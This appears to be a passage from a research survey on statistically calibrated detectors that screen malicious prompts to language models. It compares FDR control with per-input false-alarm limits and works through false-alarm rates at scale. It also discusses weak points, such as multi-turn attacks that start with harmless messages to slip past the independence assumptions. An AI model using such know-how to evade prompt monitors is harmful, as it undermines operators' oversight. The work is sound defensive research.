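Published tests of this kind appear to be rare, and this one was easier than live screening. Lee and colleagues drew the reference prompts and the harmless prompts in each batch at random from the same pool, so exchangeability held by design. The test was also easier because a fifth of each batch was malicious. With 2,000 calibration prompts and an α of 0.10, ordinary BH can flag a single prompt in a batch of 100, but in a batch of 10,000 it must flag either none or at least 50. If only ten of those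 10,000 were malicious, it would either miss them all or flag at least 40 harmless prompts.

| Work | What counts as normal | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | An image like the classifier's training data | False alarms per normal image |
| Reehorst and Schniter | An image like the training data | False alarms per normal image |
| Li and colleagues | A prompt the model usually answers correctly | False alarms per normal prompt |
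| Schirmer and colleagues | A safe output sequence | False alarms per safe sequence |
| Conf-Guard | A harmless conversation | Missed attacks, not false alarms |
| Qian and colleagues | A stream from a known attack method | False alarms at one point in the stream |
| Lee and colleagues | A harmless prompt | Expected share of alarms that are false |

Researchers have used FDR control with language models for tasks other than screening incoming prompts. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies BH across documents to find those that a model probably trained on. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-BH to limit false findings about a model's behaviour, and *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) includes an experiment on language-model alignment.

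One reason to use per-input rules is that a chatbot has to decide whether to answer a prompt before the rest of the batch arrives, while BH needs the whole batch. An operator could use a per-input rule to block prompts immediately and BH to choose which prompts people should review later.

### What a per-input limit means at scale

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and its detector catches 90% of malicious ones. The table uses the ratio of expected counts to compare an assumed prevalence of 0.1% with the 20% in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

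| Per-input false-alarm rate | False alarms a day, 0.1% malicious | False share, 0.1% malicious | False share, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 99% | 31% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 98% | 18% |
| 1% | 999 | 92% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 53% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10% | 0.04% |

If 0.1% of inputs were anomalous, the 5% and 10% false-positive rates common in these studies would make nearly every alarm false. Reducing the share of alarms that are false to 10% would require a per-input false-positive rate of 0.01%, and the operator would need at least 9,999 calibration prompts to flag anything at that threshold.

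The assumed 90% detection rate is also optimistic for such a strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, cites earlier evidence that a monitor can rank cases well without giving useful early alerts at low false-alarm rates.

Unlike FDR control, a per-input limit also caps the expected number of false alarms. At 0.1%, the cap is about 100 a day for this traffic, whether there are ten attacks or 1,000.

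### Changing users and topics

Harmless prompts change as a service gains new users and topics, and reweighting can't correct for topics that are missing from the calibration set.

Attacks also change, which matters for methods calibrated on them. When Conf-Guard was calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, it still stopped the guaranteed share of attacks in most cases, but not all.

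Li and colleagues found that calibrating on a mixture of their two question sets slightly improved detection in most cases. They again set the thresholds to give a 10% false-alarm rate, so this result does not show that calibration data from a different distribution are safe to use. An operator who relied on the p-values alone could have had a different false-alarm rate.

### Related messages in one conversation

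Messages in the same conversation tend to share a topic, language and writing style, so false alarms can cluster, for example when a harmless user asks 30 questions about poisons for a detective novel.

Related messages also make a calibration set less informative than the same number of independent messages would be. Suppose the set contains 10,000 messages from 200 conversations of 50 messages each. If whether one message exceeds the cut-off has a correlation of 0.5 with whether another message in the same conversation does, the set estimates the false-alarm rate about as precisely as 390 independent messages would.

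Attacks that develop over several turns can also violate the assumption, required by BH's guarantee for conformal p-values, that anomalies are independent of the inliers. An attacker may begin with harmless messages, which are inliers, and then send malicious ones that depend on them.

One solution is to treat each conversation as a single input. An operator could take the highest anomaly score in each conversation, compare it with the highest scores in harmless calibration conversations, and apply BH to the resulting p-values. This allows any dependence within a conversation, as long as the conversations are independent. If the same person or program starts many of them, the operator may need one score per user instead.

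With this approach, BH can flag a conversation only after it ends, too late to stop an attack in progress. Long conversations also have more chances to produce a high score, so false alarms will become more common if conversations get longer after calibration.

### Unusual but harmless prompts

A prompt in a rare language or a pasted error log can be anomalous but harmless, so a reviewer looking for attacks would count it as a false alarm.

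An input's unusualness is some evidence that it is harmful. In Conf-Guard's tests, adding the distance from harmless examples to the classifier usually reduced false refusals. But at the same false-refusal rate, the method missed more attacks when the harmless conversations came from real users than when they were computer-generated. This may be because real conversations are more varied, but the attacks in the two tests also differed.

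To make the guarantee apply to harmless prompts, a team would have to calibrate on a random sample of harmless traffic, including strange prompts. This can greatly reduce power. Suppose 0.5% of harmless prompts score at least as high as a typical attack. The attack's p-value will be about 0.005, and BH with an α of 0.10 can flag the attack only if it flags at least 5% of the batch. If only 0.1% of prompts are malicious, BH will usually miss the attack. A larger calibration set would only make the 0.5% estimate more accurate, so the team would need a detector that separates harmful prompts from merely unusual ones.
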